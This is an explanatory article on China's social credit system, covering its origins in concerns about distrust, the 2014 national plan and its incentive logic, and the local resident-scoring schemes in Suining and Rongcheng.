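# China's social credit system: scoring trustworthiness to make up for distrust

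## What social credit means and the distrust it was meant to repair

China's social credit system is the government's collective name for many separate records, lists, grades and local programmes. All are meant to reward people, companies and officials who keep promises and obey the law, and to penalise those who do not. Researchers began work on the idea in 1999, and in 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, made it a national plan.

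China has no national social credit score for each citizen. Some towns have given residents points, some private companies have scored their customers, and government agencies grade firms. Each scheme has its own rules, and no agency combines the results into a single score.

Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis on how the system came about, divides the existing system into four parts. Databases hold information on people and firms. Public websites let employers, lenders and business partners look up much of it. Blacklists name people and firms that an agency has found in breach of particular rules. The fourth part is joint punishment, in which other agencies penalise those on the list. In Knight's example, a company blacklisted for a minor food safety problem may fail to get a bank loan, a government contract or planning approval, even though these have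 little to do with food. Officials describe this with the slogan "those deemed untrustworthy in one area shall be restricted everywhere". *Rule of Trust* (2018), by legal scholars, describes much the same sequence, in which officials gather information, share it, label the person or firm, and punish jointly.

Ministries and local governments built their own versions of the social credit system. Around 2019, when activity was at its height, the central government was tracking about 650 city schemes, according to research by Knight reported in The Wire China, a business magazine. *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (Szwajnoch, 2025), a study of the bureaucracy behind the scheme, suggests that "system of systems" might be a better name, since the parts connect only in places. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, counts thousands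 of governing documents but finds no clear definition of "credit", which the parts were supposed to measure.

### Credit, good faith and trust

The Chinese word translated as "credit", *xinyong*, is broader than the financial sense English readers tend to give it. A person with good *xinyong* repays loans and also keeps appointments. Officials also constantly use the word *chengxin*, which means honesty and good faith, and which translators render as "sincerity", "integrity" or "trustworthiness". Szwajnoch argues that "credit" conveys the system's purpose poorly and that *chengxin* is central to how officials talk about it. The Communist Party includes *chengxin* among the twelve "core socialist values" it has promoted since 2012.

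Knight recounts that the planners spent years looking for a Chinese theory of credit broader than the financial one. The broad sense prevailed in the early 2010s, and the system came to cover the market, the courts, government and society at large. The word *xinyong* made this easy because it was already broad enough for officials to deal with matters such as jaywalking under it.

Trust, trustworthiness and assurance also have different meanings. Suppose a woman pays a decorator half his fee in advance, gives him her keys and goes to work. She has *trust* in him if she expects him to do the job although he could keep the money without doing it. He has *trustworthiness* if his character would lead him to do it anyway, and she may be wrong about that. Now suppose she knows nothing about his character, but knows that if he didn't do the job, a court would make him repay her and his next customer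 would hear about it. She can then expect him to do the job without holding any view of his honesty, and this expectation is *assurance*.

The cases look alike from the outside because the walls get painted in each. But a blacklist works through assurance, giving the decorator a reason to finish and the customer a reason to expect that he will. Chinese officials wanted more than assurance. The State Council's 2014 plan aimed to raise honesty across society.

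### From acquaintances to strangers

The usual explanation of why China needed such a scheme starts with a change in whom people dealt with. For decades after 1949, Knight writes, Chinese people dealt mostly with people they already knew. Villagers lived among kin, and city workers belonged to a work unit, or *danwei*, which organised their lives from birth to death. Chinese writers call this a "society of familiars". It is hard to keep cheating people in such a society, because potential victims have already heard about the cheating.

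The market reforms that began at the end of the 1970s broke this up. Private business grew from nothing to more than two-thirds of the country's output, and hundreds of millions of people left home to find work. Shoppers now bought food from companies at the far end of long supply chains. Courts still enforced contracts poorly, regulators were new to the job, and many officials were corrupt. Counterfeits, petty fraud and tainted medicine became common. Companies also failed to pay one another. Szwajnoch traces the first credit ratings of Chinese firms to the "triangle debt" of the late 1980s and 1990s, when one company could not pay a second, which then could not pay a third.

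Chinese scholars and politicians came to speak of a "moral crisis". By this they meant, as Knight reports it, that a critical mass of people fail to follow the rules of living together even though they find those rules more or less acceptable. These people presumably cheat because they expect others to cheat them, and every new fraud confirms the expectation. If that is right, the remedy is information and enforcement rather than moral instruction, so that people no longer lose money by dealing honestly.

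Others in the Party saw a deeper decay. Wang Huning, one of its most influential theorists, and like-minded thinkers held that Chinese society had gone from utopian belief to nihilism and then to hedonism, and that the state had to rebuild its culture and morals to secure stability. Both views shaped social credit, which regulators could support as a register of who breaks the rules and moralists could support as a way to make people better.

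A case from 2008 illustrates what people were worried about. Suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk test as rich in protein, to milk for infant formula. Six babies died and 54,000 others went to hospital. The affair implicated 22 companies and a number of officials, and the premier, Wen Jiabao, apologised in public and criticised lax business ethics. Parents cannot test milk powder themselves, so they depend on the brand, its suppliers and the inspectors, all of whom had failed in this case.

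The other case concerned private people. Someone whom the public regarded as a Good Samaritan, a person who stops to help a stranger, was sued for damages. The suit, which ended in March 2008, caused a national outcry. Whatever the merits of the claim, anyone who followed the news could conclude that it was safer not to help strangers.

The first outlines of the social credit system are some years older than either case, so neither can have inspired it, but both are relevant to how it grew. Party leaders announced in 2011 that the system would extend beyond finance, and Szwajnoch lists adulterated food and intellectual property theft among the problems that prompted this decision.

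### How low was trust?

Survey researchers disputed that trust in China had collapsed, or at least could not find the collapse in their data, but officials and journalists treated it as obvious. ChinaFile's *Why Are There No Credit Scores in China?* (2014) opens by saying that few would dispute it.

Researchers usually measure social trust with a question from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. It asks whether, generally speaking, most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. China has for years ranked close to the top, and *How Does Political Trust Affect Social Trust* (2012) describes the contrast between this high measured trust and the public alarm about trust as a puzzle.

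There is little evidence that people in mainland China gave interviewers the safe answer about trust because they lived in a one-party state. In the Asian Barometer surveys of 2001 and 2002, only 2.5 percent of mainland respondents left the trust question unanswered, compared with 6 percent in Hong Kong, where people had less to fear. These figures cannot rule out falsely positive answers, but frightened respondents should have skipped the question more often.

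A better explanation is that "most people" means different people in different places. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, call the question of how wide a circle respondents have in mind the radius problem. They used World Values Survey data from 51 countries, which include questions about particular groups, such as neighbours and people one meets for the first time. The circle is wide where answers about "most people" rise and fall with answers about strangers, and narrow where they follow answers about familiar people. It was much narrower in China and other countries with a Confucian heritage than in rich Western ones, which means many Chinese respondents who said that most people can be trusted were thinking largely of people they knew. Delhey told The Local's *Survey* (2011) that the ranking corrected for radius was the first to be really comparable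 across countries.

The Asian Barometer data suggest the same thing. Rural mainlanders over 60 were the most trusting age group in the mainland, Hong Kong or Taiwan, and education made no difference to trust among rural mainlanders. In Taiwan's cities, the young and the educated were the most trusting, as researchers expect. Older farmers who rarely meet strangers may well be thinking of their fellow villagers when they answer the question.

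The high Chinese figure is therefore weaker evidence of trust than it seems. But this does not show that trust in strangers was falling, which must be true for the "moral crisis" account to hold. Steinhardt and Delhey (2020), in *Socio-Economic Modernization and the “Crisis of Trust” in China*, compared more than 1,900 people in 61 counties and districts at very different stages of development. Trust in family and familiar people was much the same everywhere, while general trust, which extends to strangers, was substantially higher in the more developed places. If markets and migration dissolved trust, general trust should have been lower there.

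*Chasing a phantom*, a later study by Steinhardt, Gong and Delhey, tracked trust over time, which a comparison of places cannot do. It combined 11 national survey samples from 1990 to 2020 and found that trust in "most people", in strangers and in neighbours had either held steady or risen modestly. The separate question about strangers matters because it avoids the problem with "most people".

Dai and Elsner (2015) disagree. *Declining Trust in Growing China* treats falling general trust as a serious problem and explains it with a model in which people in a social network play the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. The model suggests how fast growth could erode trust, but thirty years of surveys are better evidence of whether it did so in China. The popular impression of decline also calls for caution. Knight cites research showing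 that people in at least 60 countries have believed for at least 70 years that morals are getting worse, and notes that this belief is often an illusion.

Szwajnoch goes further and argues that Chinese leaders gradually turned the lack of trust into a threat, over two decades of speeches and documents, and that this threat then justified the measures. The survey record is consistent with this, but equally consistent with officials sincerely believing what most people around them believed. The survey question does not cover whether a customer will pay an invoice, whether a label is true or whether a court can collect a debt. A person can think well of most people and still refuse to buy the local milk powder. Complaints about these matters were specific and well founded. The claim that the Chinese had stopped trusting one another is the weak part of the diagnosis, and the system's moral ambitions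 rested on it.

### From a toymaker's letter to a cabinet order

The scheme began with one of these complaints. Huang Wenyun, 42, sold educational toys in the southern manufacturing city of Shenzhen, and cheap copies were reducing her profits. According to The Wire China, she toured eight American cities, interviewed business people, and came to believe that China needed a credit rating system. In 1999 she wrote to the premier, Zhu Rongji, advising him to build one, and he approved. Huang then put 300,000 yuan of her own money into a research group under the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main institute for the field.

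Lin Junyue, a sociologist who had studied in the United States, was a member of the group. It collected the full texts of 17 American laws on credit, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the files that credit bureaus keep on consumers. American bureaus mostly help lenders estimate who will repay. Lin proposed a broader "social credit system" that would judge how trustworthy businesses were. If every company were honest, Lin said in 2019, the market would be more orderly and business ethics would change too. The idea therefore had a moral aim early on, but it concerned companies. Szwajnoch dates Lin's idea to 2003, while Lin's own white paper dates the concept and its design to 1999, according to the summary in *China's Social Credit System 1999–2009* (2010), from BIIA, a trade association for business information firms.

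The government treated distrust as both an economic and a moral problem. In a 2001 report, the State Council complained that a lack of credibility distorted economic relations, raised the cost of doing business and "corrupts public morals". That year the Party's Central Committee also listed integrity among the basic virtues in a guideline on civic morality. Jiang Zemin, the Party's outgoing leader, announced at its 16th congress in 2002 that China would build a social credit system. He described it as part of a modern market economy and had mainly finance in mind.

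Over the next few years, most of the building was also in finance. In 2006 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, opened its Credit Reference Center, to which every bank must report on its borrowers. The center assesses whether people and firms can repay, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere. In 2014 it covered only about 35 percent of the population, by Szwajnoch's figures. The rest of the economy managed without information about strangers. ChinaFile reported that year that the state-owned banks lent mostly to big companies and wealthy depositors. A family with a large hospital bill used its savings or borrowed from relatives, and a small business raised money through personal connections or from lenders outside the regular banking system.

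Some cities, including Shanghai and Shenzhen, developed local credit ratings on their own between 1995 and 2003. Hangzhou began a programme in 2002 that covered civil servants as well as borrowers and drew on data from 69 government agencies.

The State Council General Office issued the first detailed national instructions, *Some Opinions Concerning the Construction of a Social Credit System* (2007), on 23 March 2007. "Opinions" are policy guidance that lower levels of government have to act on. The document opens with a list of problems, almost all commercial, that had persisted despite repeated bans: evasion of bank debts, tax evasion, business fraud, counterfeit goods and illegal fundraising. The General Office told ministries to concentrate on records of loans, taxes, contracts and product quality, and did not suggest awarding points for neighbourly behaviour.

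Even so, the General Office had already proposed many of the later system's tools in 2007. It wanted agencies to share information on platforms that identify each person by identity number and each organisation by its code. It also wanted joint punishment, so that anyone who broke a promise in one place would find it hard to do anything elsewhere, and propaganda to foster "credit consciousness in the entire society". It called for the protection of personal privacy and trade secrets but left the necessary laws for later. The main change after 2007 was in the range of conduct to which officials applied these tools.

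The same document created an interministerial joint conference to coordinate the work. The central bank and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, lead the conference. The NDRC also runs the main database of public credit information, while the Supreme People's Court keeps the list of people and firms that fail to obey its judgments. Provinces have their own coordinating groups. The national conference began with 16 agencies, most of them concerned with money and trade. It had 35 members by 2012 and 47 by 2017, and many of the new members had non-financial problems to solve.

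## The national plan of 2014

In June 2014 the State Council issued its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System*, which gave the members of this conference, and every local government, common tasks to finish by 2020. Most of the document concerns business. It also contains the theory of incentives behind the later lists and grades, but its idea of credit is unclear, which caused trouble for years.

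### The problem, the four areas and the targets

The State Council complained that China had no credit reporting system covering the whole of society and that existing records were full of gaps. It judged that people gained too little by keeping trust and lost too little by breaking it. Its list of problems included commercial abuses such as fraud and counterfeiting, as well as industrial accidents, unsafe food and medicine, and academic misconduct. It also conceded that the honesty of government and the credibility of the courts fell short of what the public expected.

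The State Council believed a working system would make doing business cheaper and so reduce the need for officials to interfere in the economy. It also believed the system would ease social conflict and improve China's reputation abroad.

The tasks fall into four areas. In government, officials should honour contracts, borrow lawfully, avoid tampering with statistics and stop shielding local firms that break the rules. In commerce, the instructions range from mine safety to advertising, and most require a regulator to keep records on firms, sort them by record and exclude the worst. The third area, society, covers hospitals, welfare, schools, sport, pollution, charities, individuals and the internet. In the justice system, courts, prosecutors and police should publish more about their cases, and courts should enforce more of their judgments. The political scientist Pei (2020) points out in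 *China's Social Credit System* that commerce takes up more of the plan than government bodies, officials or ordinary citizens do.

By 2020 the country should "basically" have the necessary laws and standards, a credit reporting system covering all of society and based on shared information, and a system of credit supervision. It should also have a fairly mature market in credit services, with rewards and punishments in full operation. The State Council also wanted a general rise in honesty, a large rise in public satisfaction and a marked improvement in economic and social order. It set no numerical measure for any of these targets.

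### How the incentives should work

In this theory, the cost of breaking trust is too low when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. In an invented example, a dairy can save 100,000 yuan by skipping a safety test. Inspectors catch one such dairy in four and fine it 200,000 yuan. The expected fine is therefore 50,000 yuan, which is less than the dairy saves by skipping the test.

The State Council's remedy for distrust begins with recording conduct. Each ministry keeps electronic credit files on the firms and professionals in its field, and each local government collects its own departments' records. Everyone has a single identity code, as does every organisation, so officials can tell when two files concern the same person or firm.

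Next, agencies share the records. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese governance at Leiden University, recalls in *How Orwellian Is China's Social Credit System?* that local governments in the 1990s communicated so badly that someone convicted in one town could move to the next and start again. With shared files, officials in a new town could see the dairy's record if its owner moved there.

The third step is to *reward or punish*. Firms with good records get priority and simpler paperwork, which officials call a green channel. Regulators can blacklist firms with bad records or shut them out of a market, trade associations can censure them, and customers and lenders who look up their records can refuse to deal with them. The State Council also wanted rewards for people who report offenders. Joint punishment would make anyone who broke trust "meet with difficulty at every step".

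Suppose the dairy now also stands to lose loans, contracts and privileges worth 300,000 yuan. Its total loss if caught is 500,000 yuan, a quarter of that is 125,000, and skipping the test no longer pays. In general, cheating stops paying when

*G* < *p* × (*F* + *J* + *R*)

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine, *J* the loss that other agencies and customers add, and *R* the value of the privileges that come with a clean record. The plan contains no such formula, but most of its measures raise *J* and *R*. That is cheap for a state with too few inspectors, because *p* can stay at one in four.

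It also means that the one dairy in four that gets caught is punished for the other three as well. Creemers (2018) writes in *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems—So Far* that blacklisting is disproportionate by design, since it comes on top of the direct punishment for the offence. The added punishment also makes mistakes more harmful, and Pei warns that even a small error rate in a system of this size could harm a very large number of innocent people.

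The remaining steps are to *publicise* and *educate*. The media praise honest firms and expose dishonest ones, which warns customers and shames offenders. Schools, workplaces and villages teach honesty, with help from "morality classrooms", a Sincerity Activity Week and a Credit Record Care Day. The State Council hoped that honesty would eventually become a habit.

Records and penalties can supply assurance, but the plan relies mostly on education to build trustworthiness, and education is the part of the plan with the fewest new ideas. The plan's calendar includes the day named after Lei Feng, a selfless soldier whom the Party has held up as a model since the 1960s.

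The plan also provides for objections, complaints, privacy and some leniency towards people who have corrected minor lapses. Officials were slow to act on these provisions. The central authorities did not encourage credit repair in earnest until 2019, according to *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, an essay in The China Story by Vincent Brussee, who has written a book on the system.

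### Individuals, professions and internet users

The State Council devoted a short passage to private individuals. It wanted a credit record for every person in the country, covering economic and social conduct and drawing on the national population database. In other passages, it called for recording traffic offences in people's files and blacklisting those who cheat to get social housing or welfare. It also wanted education authorities to look into linking students' credit evaluations to examinations and admissions.

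The plan put certain professions first, including civil servants, lawyers, accountants, doctors, teachers, researchers, journalists, tour guides and vets. Dishonesty in these jobs can do unusual damage because clients can seldom check the work. When the government issued more detailed guidelines in December 2016, civil servants and doctors were among the first groups due to have records, according to Xinhua's *China speeds up creation of social credit system* (2016).

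The State Council also called for assessing internet users' behaviour online, giving each user a credit grade, and blacklisting those who commit fraud, spread rumours or seriously violate other people's rights. People on the blacklist would face limits on what they could do online. Pei finds this the most ominous provision in the plan, with reason, since "rumour" can easily cover unwelcome political news. But the provision was largely not carried out. According to Szwajnoch, the agencies responsible for the internet blacklist had too little interest in carrying out the order.

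The State Council ordered records, lists and grades, each within its own field, and did not order that they be combined into a single score for each citizen. MERICS also concludes that an all-encompassing score was never part of the original plan. Two details may have misled readers. The "unified social credit code" sounds like a rating but is an identity number. In the common English translation, officials are to record the "credit ranking" of lawyers, teachers and other professionals, but for these professions the Chinese text provides only for credit records and wider use of professional credit reports. It does provide for grading some individuals, including internet users and professional athletes.

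The central government left open the use of scores. In its 2016 guidelines on individuals, according to Pei, it told officials to explore ways of managing creditworthiness scores, and by then some towns were already giving residents points. A system without scores can still be harsh, since being on a blacklist that every agency enforces may be worse than having a low score that nobody uses.

### One word for debts, offences and morals

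The State Council used the same vocabulary for three different qualities: whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a business obeys the rules, and whether a person is decent. Its examples of "trust-breaking" include evading loan repayments, withholding migrant workers' wages, plagiarising a dissertation, evading tax and spreading rumours online.

The planners had practical reasons for this broad definition. Weak enforcement lay behind many of the problems, so one set of databases and penalties could serve many regulators. Creemers notes that lenders also needed other evidence about the many people who had no borrowing history. The broad definition also gave each ministry a reason to join, because each could bring its own problem. MERICS describes the result as a flexible tool that officials can quickly turn to new priorities, as they did with quarantine rules during the Covid-19 pandemic.

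According to The China Story, Chinese lawyers objected that the concept had become far too general. They argued that credit should remain about finance or compliance with the law and have very little to do with social behaviour or petty misconduct, such as eating on the underground.

The planners made what philosophers would call a category mistake by treating different kinds of things as if they were the same kind. A missed loan payment breaks a contract, and it may result from illness or a bad harvest. A traffic offence breaks a rule of the state but no promise to anyone in particular. Meanness may break neither a rule nor a promise. The state can record all three, but there is no common unit for measuring a speeding ticket against unpaid bills.

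The State Council offered no evidence that these kinds of conduct tend to go together. A link is plausible when they are closely related. A firm that cheats on its taxes may be more likely to cheat on safety, for example, and regulators could test this with their own records. The link becomes harder to believe as the list grows to include rumours and examinations.

The vagueness also let officials use the language of credit against conduct that they simply disliked. Creemers mentions a mayor who tried to penalise frequent job-hopping, although an employee who gives proper notice breaks neither a law nor a promise. MERICS reports that during the pandemic the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected Covid-19 patient. Some officials were confused by the term itself. When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what social credit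 was, one replied, "I really can't figure it out", and asked whether the scholars could explain it.

### Records on officials and governments

The State Council called honesty in government the "crux" of the system because the public follows the example of officials. It ordered a file on every civil servant, containing declarations of personal affairs, an integrity record, annual appraisals and any breaches of law, discipline or contract. Superiors were to use the file when they promoted, rewarded or punished people. Files on police and justice officials were to include any bending of the law for private ends and any failure to act. The State Council also proposed trial credit ratings for local governments that issue bonds.

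More detailed orders followed in December 2016, when the State Council's *China to enhance government credibility* (2016) announced a public record of authorities and officials who break contracts. An authority on the record must explain itself and correct the fault by a deadline, and it loses marks in its performance evaluation. Pei adds that the record was to include court judgments, administrative penalties and disciplinary sanctions, and that the national website, Credit China, was to publish the entries gradually. Provinces then wrote their own versions. The Jiangsu provincial government (2019) focused mainly on records and penalties, and gave priority to cases of official dishonesty that harm the public or fair trade.

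The files on officials are harder to assess. Szwajnoch examined the "trustworthiness dossiers" that many agencies keep on officials, lawyers and others, and found their scope and use unclear. Some serve only the agency's internal management. Much of what the State Council wanted in a civil servant's file, such as appraisals and disciplinary findings, was material that personnel departments would have held anyway.

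The courts have treated some local governments much as they treat other debtors. Sixth Tone's *County Government on Legal Naughty List for Unpaid Debts* reports that Fengxin county in Jiangxi province allegedly owed a construction company more than 300 million yuan. The county had paid for a project with rental rights to land, and a dispute began when the land rose in value from about 100 million yuan to nearly 430 million. According to court documents that circulated online, a court froze the county's assets and put its government on the list of judgment defaulters. The listing restricted flights, train journeys and better hotels for the county head and other senior officials. The county did not deny the case and promised to respect the verdict. More than 20 other county-level governments were reportedly on such lists.

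Elsewhere, the state has been more lenient with its own agencies than with people and companies. A person or company on a serious blacklist can lose access to flights, loans or a whole line of business. MERICS finds that work on government agencies has gone mainly into assessing their performance and giving them incentives, with much less effort on sanctions. Part of the reason is practical, since a travel ban cannot apply to a county government, and cutting its budget hurts residents who had no part in its contracts. Restricting the travel of a county's leaders, as happened in Fengxin, is one way around this. But Communist Party organisations are exempt from the system altogether, even though Party committees outrank the governments at the same level.

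Nine years after the plan, officials' broken promises were still a national problem. Global Times' *NDRC urges improvement of govt integrity, creating better climate for private sector* (2023) reports that the planning ministry, the NDRC, complained in a notice of "new officials ignoring old accounts", meaning that they refused to honour what their predecessors had signed. The NDRC again promised a record of governments that break contracts with private firms. This time it added financial penalties, limiting their money from the central budget and their applications to issue certain bonds.

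### What existed by the end of 2020

The targets were loose enough for officials to claim progress on all of them. The evidence supports a more mixed verdict.

| Target for 2020 | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Basic laws and standards | Partly met: many rules and local regulations, but the national law was only an internal draft |
| Credit reporting across society, with shared information | Missed: identity codes largely in place, but agencies shared only part of their records |
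| Credit supervision | Partly met: a national register of companies' violations, alongside a patchwork of ratings by sector and region |
| A market in credit services | Partly met: the central bank gave none of eight private pilots a permanent licence and set up a joint company with them |
| Rewards and punishments in full operation | Partly met: the courts' list worked well, while other lists varied from city to city |
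| More honesty, satisfaction and order | Impossible to judge: the plan set no starting point and no measure |

The failure to share information matters most because the theory depends on sharing. Only 10 to 25 percent of the records on various sectors' blacklists effectively reached the central databases, according to figures that MERICS cites. Even the best-standardised databases were less than 90 percent complete. In one case, a foreign company's serious offence appeared on one official platform but not on another. Officials boasted of 50 billion pieces of information nationwide, but MERICS found at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident in the model cities. Some of those cities were still uploading spreadsheets, occasionally as images. In the formula, *J* was much smaller than planned for anyone whose record stayed in the office that made it.

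Brussee blames vague aims, inadequate funding and fighting between agencies, which he considers the usual problems of government computer projects. The plan contributed to all three. The State Council never defined credit, told governments at every level to pay their share of the costs from their own budgets, and asked dozens of bodies with different interests to write their own implementation plans.

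Chinese leaders often set a broad goal, let local officials experiment and keep what works. Brussee accepts that this is normal but thinks it suited social credit badly, because databases need common standards. A town can test a subsidy on its own, but its credit files are of little use to another town unless both record the same things in the same format.

Szwajnoch, who analysed more than 400 Chinese documents, puts more weight on the agencies' interests. Szwajnoch finds that coordination had already failed among the central ministries, whereas scholars of China usually describe a clear central order that local officials then bend to their own ends. The ministries tended to use social credit to support what they were doing anyway. Agencies even counted grades and evaluations as contributions to the system when they had no clear connection to it. This fits Brussee's account, since an undefined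 goal makes such reporting easy. Szwajnoch also concludes that the system added little to the state's control over individuals, because it mostly reused existing data and penalties.

Some of the basic work was still unfinished years later. Brussee writes in The China Story that agencies were still failing to share data properly, and that in 2023 the central authorities issued fewer new social credit documents than in any year since 2014. The plan had also encouraged local governments to run their own trials, and some used these trials to score their residents.

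## Points for residents in Suining, Rongcheng and "Meritown"

A points scheme gives each resident a score that rises or falls when they do something on an official list. Most Chinese cities never had one. Kuo's legal study *Social Credit System in China* (2024) reports that at least 21 cities had such schemes in May 2019. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University, puts the number at 19 out of about 330 cities. The most notorious scheme, which predates the national plan, began in 2010 in Suining, a county of 1.3 million people in Jiangsu province.

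### Suining's four classes

In 2007 Suining had the lowest output per person of Jiangsu's 52 counties, and Knight describes how its leaders partly blamed the residents. A book that the county's Party committee published in 2009 called them combative and highly litigious. The Party secretary, Wang Tianqi, had started by disciplining officials. After a drunk official drove into five children in January 2008, killing two, the county banned officials from drinking at lunch and dismissed 18 of them for daytime drinking within a year. The points scheme extended this discipline to other residents.

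Officials consulted the public by going door to door, holding meetings and collecting 5,000 questionnaires, and they revised the plan 19 times. The Party committee approved the rules in September 2009, and officials began recording people's conduct in January 2010.

Each resident started with 1,000 points, and Kuo found that these were divided among four kinds of record. The county called the whole score credit, but commercial conduct, such as repaying loans and performing contracts, accounted for only 150 points. Taxes, utility bills and social insurance accounted for 120. Another 200 covered criminal and administrative punishments and lost civil suits, although losing a civil suit does not necessarily mean that a person is dishonest. The remaining 530 points went to "social administration", which included theft, bribery, traffic offences, domestic violence, family planning, cult activities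 and spreading rumours.

The rules listed 29 acts, worth between 10 and 100 points each. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy or selling counterfeits. They lost 50 for theft, traffic offences or breaches of family morality, and 100 for spreading false information or libel. According to Econlife (2018), an economics blog, they could also gain 50 points for looking after an elderly parent and 10 for helping the poor.

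Each resident's point total put them in one of four classes. Shanghai Daily's *County publicly rates its residents A-D* describes what the county promised people in the top two classes. *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, Mistreanu's (2018) report for Foreign Policy magazine, describes what happened to people at the top and bottom.

| Class | Points | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 970 | Preference for business licences, car licences, bank loans and education; the highest scorers also got faster promotion and access to top schools |
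| B | 850 to 969 | The same preference for licences, loans and education |
| C | 600 to 849 | A "credit warning" |
| D | Below 600 | Limits on some permits and social services |

A single 35-point deduction was enough to move someone from class A to class B. A couple who had a second child dropped to 965 points, which put them in B, the same class as counterfeiters. People had to lose more than 150 points to fall to C on points alone, but some punishments put them there directly. Anyone expelled from the Party or from a government post stayed in C for three years, and anyone sentenced to prison stayed for five. After two months of scoring, only 24 people in the county were in C or D.

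The county had planned to publish results every quarter, but a few weeks after scoring began, officials decided to publish interim results, hoping to interest more people in the scheme. The first came out in March 2010. Global Voices' *China county citizens subject to moral appraisal* (2010) counted 812 names on the first list, which appeared on a government website. Knight found that the first two batches listed 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, along with each person's name, address and score. The local newspaper printed them on its front page.

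Suining's officials were proud of the scheme and gave interviews to Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper known for its investigations. It published a scathing article, and other papers followed. *New law allows public posting of citizens' credit records* (Shang, 2010), a report in the state-run China Daily, described the anger of internet users and legal experts over privacy and civil rights. Some critics compared the ratings to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupiers had issued in China during the Second World War. Others said the county was applying family discipline to the business of a state.

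Critics' main objections, according to Kuo, were that a government might not be able to score its own citizens impartially and that many of the scored acts had nothing to do with credit. The rule on petitions supports both objections. In China, a petition is a complaint that a citizen takes to officials, often to higher officials about lower ones. According to Mistreanu, residents of Suining lost points if they petitioned higher authorities illegally. The county could therefore deduct points from residents for complaining about it.

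Zhu Pinwu, the head of the county's credit office, replied that the scores were "scientifically calculated". He defended using private information, saying it reflected a person's *suzhi*, or overall quality. The county's propaganda department wrote to the newspaper that the scheme also scored officials, and that its aim was to improve citizens' credit, not the citizens themselves. That aim is hard to reconcile with the county's 2009 plan, which proposed using credit information to "mould the masses into greater levels of trust". The county then published a 10,000-word defence called *Who Will Listen to Suining?*, which disappeared a few days later.

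Mistreanu and Kuo write that the county gave up the scheme, but Knight finds that officials removed some of the deductions, continued the scheme, and kept the details from the press. Kuo's own evidence fits Knight's account better, since an official admitted four years later that the scores had fewer uses and less effect than the county had expected. The scandal did not discourage Jiangsu province, whose 2015 plan again encouraged counties to build their own systems.

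### Rongcheng's grades

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, avoided the worst of Suining's mistakes. It launched its scheme in late 2013 and issued detailed rules in 2016. Officials and researchers told Mistreanu that the city was the best example of the system working as intended, and foreign reporters have visited often.

When Mistreanu visited, the city's credit office had eight staff, too few to watch 740,000 adults, so they relied on records other bodies already produced, such as traffic penalties, tax payments and court judgments. He Junning, the deputy director, said any change in points "needs to be backed by official facts with official documents". He argued that this limits subjective judgement and mostly confines penalties to breaches of laws and regulations.

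The 2016 rules still listed 570 ways for an individual to lose points and 150 ways to gain them. The city also scored companies, villages and some 140 Party and government departments, whereas the national system exempts Party organisations.

Everyone began with 1,000 points, in the middle of grade A.

| Grade | Points under the 2016 rules | The city's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Above 1,050 | Model of creditworthiness |
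| AA | 1,030 to 1,049 | Exceptional creditworthiness |
| A+ | 1,001 to 1,029 | Creditworthy |
| A | 1,000 | Creditworthy |
| A− | 960 to 999 | Creditworthy |
| B | 850 to 959 | Creditworthiness warning |
| C | 600 to 849 | Untrustworthy |
| D | Below 600 | Seriously untrustworthy |

As in Suining, serious offences determined a resident's grade regardless of points. Police detention, expulsion from the Party, or being the legal representative of a company on the courts' list of judgment defaulters meant a C. Residents who were on the list themselves got a D, as did anyone convicted of an intentional crime.

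People with a B faced mild consequences: reminders, interviews, "education" and closer scrutiny. People with a C or D lost welfare benefits, subsidies and official honours, and had trouble getting loans, government contracts and public jobs. The authorities could also suspend or cancel their professional qualifications. These consequences were in addition to any penalties a court or the police had already imposed.

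In 2018, residents graded AAA could rent public bicycles without a deposit, ride them free for an hour and a half, and get about $50 off their heating each winter. By 2022 the city had 209 such benefits, run by 55 departments. Buses were free for AAA residents and half price for those with AA. Hospitals waived the deposit on bills below 50,000 yuan for AAA residents and below 20,000 yuan for AA residents. Both grades could also borrow up to 300,000 yuan without a guarantor, with more than 30 percent off the interest.

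### One resident's year

A hypothetical resident of Rongcheng begins the year with a clean record. Mistreanu reported the point values below in 2018, and the grades follow the 2016 limits.

| Event | Change | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | | 1,000 | A |
| Traffic ticket in February | −5 | 995 | A− |
| Award from a city department in May | +5 | 1,000 | A |
| City award in August for helping her family through hardship | +30 | 1,030 | AA |
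| Traffic ticket in October | −5 | 1,025 | A+ |
| Drunk driving in December | Direct drop | | B |

Her two traffic tickets are for the same offence, and each takes five points off her score. Beyond those points, the February ticket brings only a fine, but the October ticket also takes away her AA grade, so she loses the cheaper loan and the waived hospital deposit. Any scheme that ties benefits to grade limits has this fault, because the real penalty depends on how close the person is to a limit.

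Kuo and Mistreanu also disagree about the December entry. Kuo, working from the 2016 rules, gives a B for drunk driving, while Mistreanu reports a C. The resident would get a talking-to for a B but could lose her benefits for a C. Kuo's reading of the written rules is probably more reliable.

Most residents' scores changed much less. A driver who started with 1,000 points would need nine traffic tickets to fall to B, and a resident without a city award would need six awards from departments to reach AA. About 90 percent of the population had an A in 2018. Lenders and employers could therefore learn almost nothing about most people from the score, except that they had neither broken the law seriously nor attracted official praise.

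### Villages and neighbourhoods

Some of the stranger stories about Rongcheng come from separate schemes run by villages and housing estates. South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system* describes one village where a man earned two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. Another villager got 30 points for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan, and two people got ten points each for having a son serving in the army in Tibet. Villagers lost points for littering and neglecting elderly parents. The village committee gave high scorers rice, cooking oil and cash.

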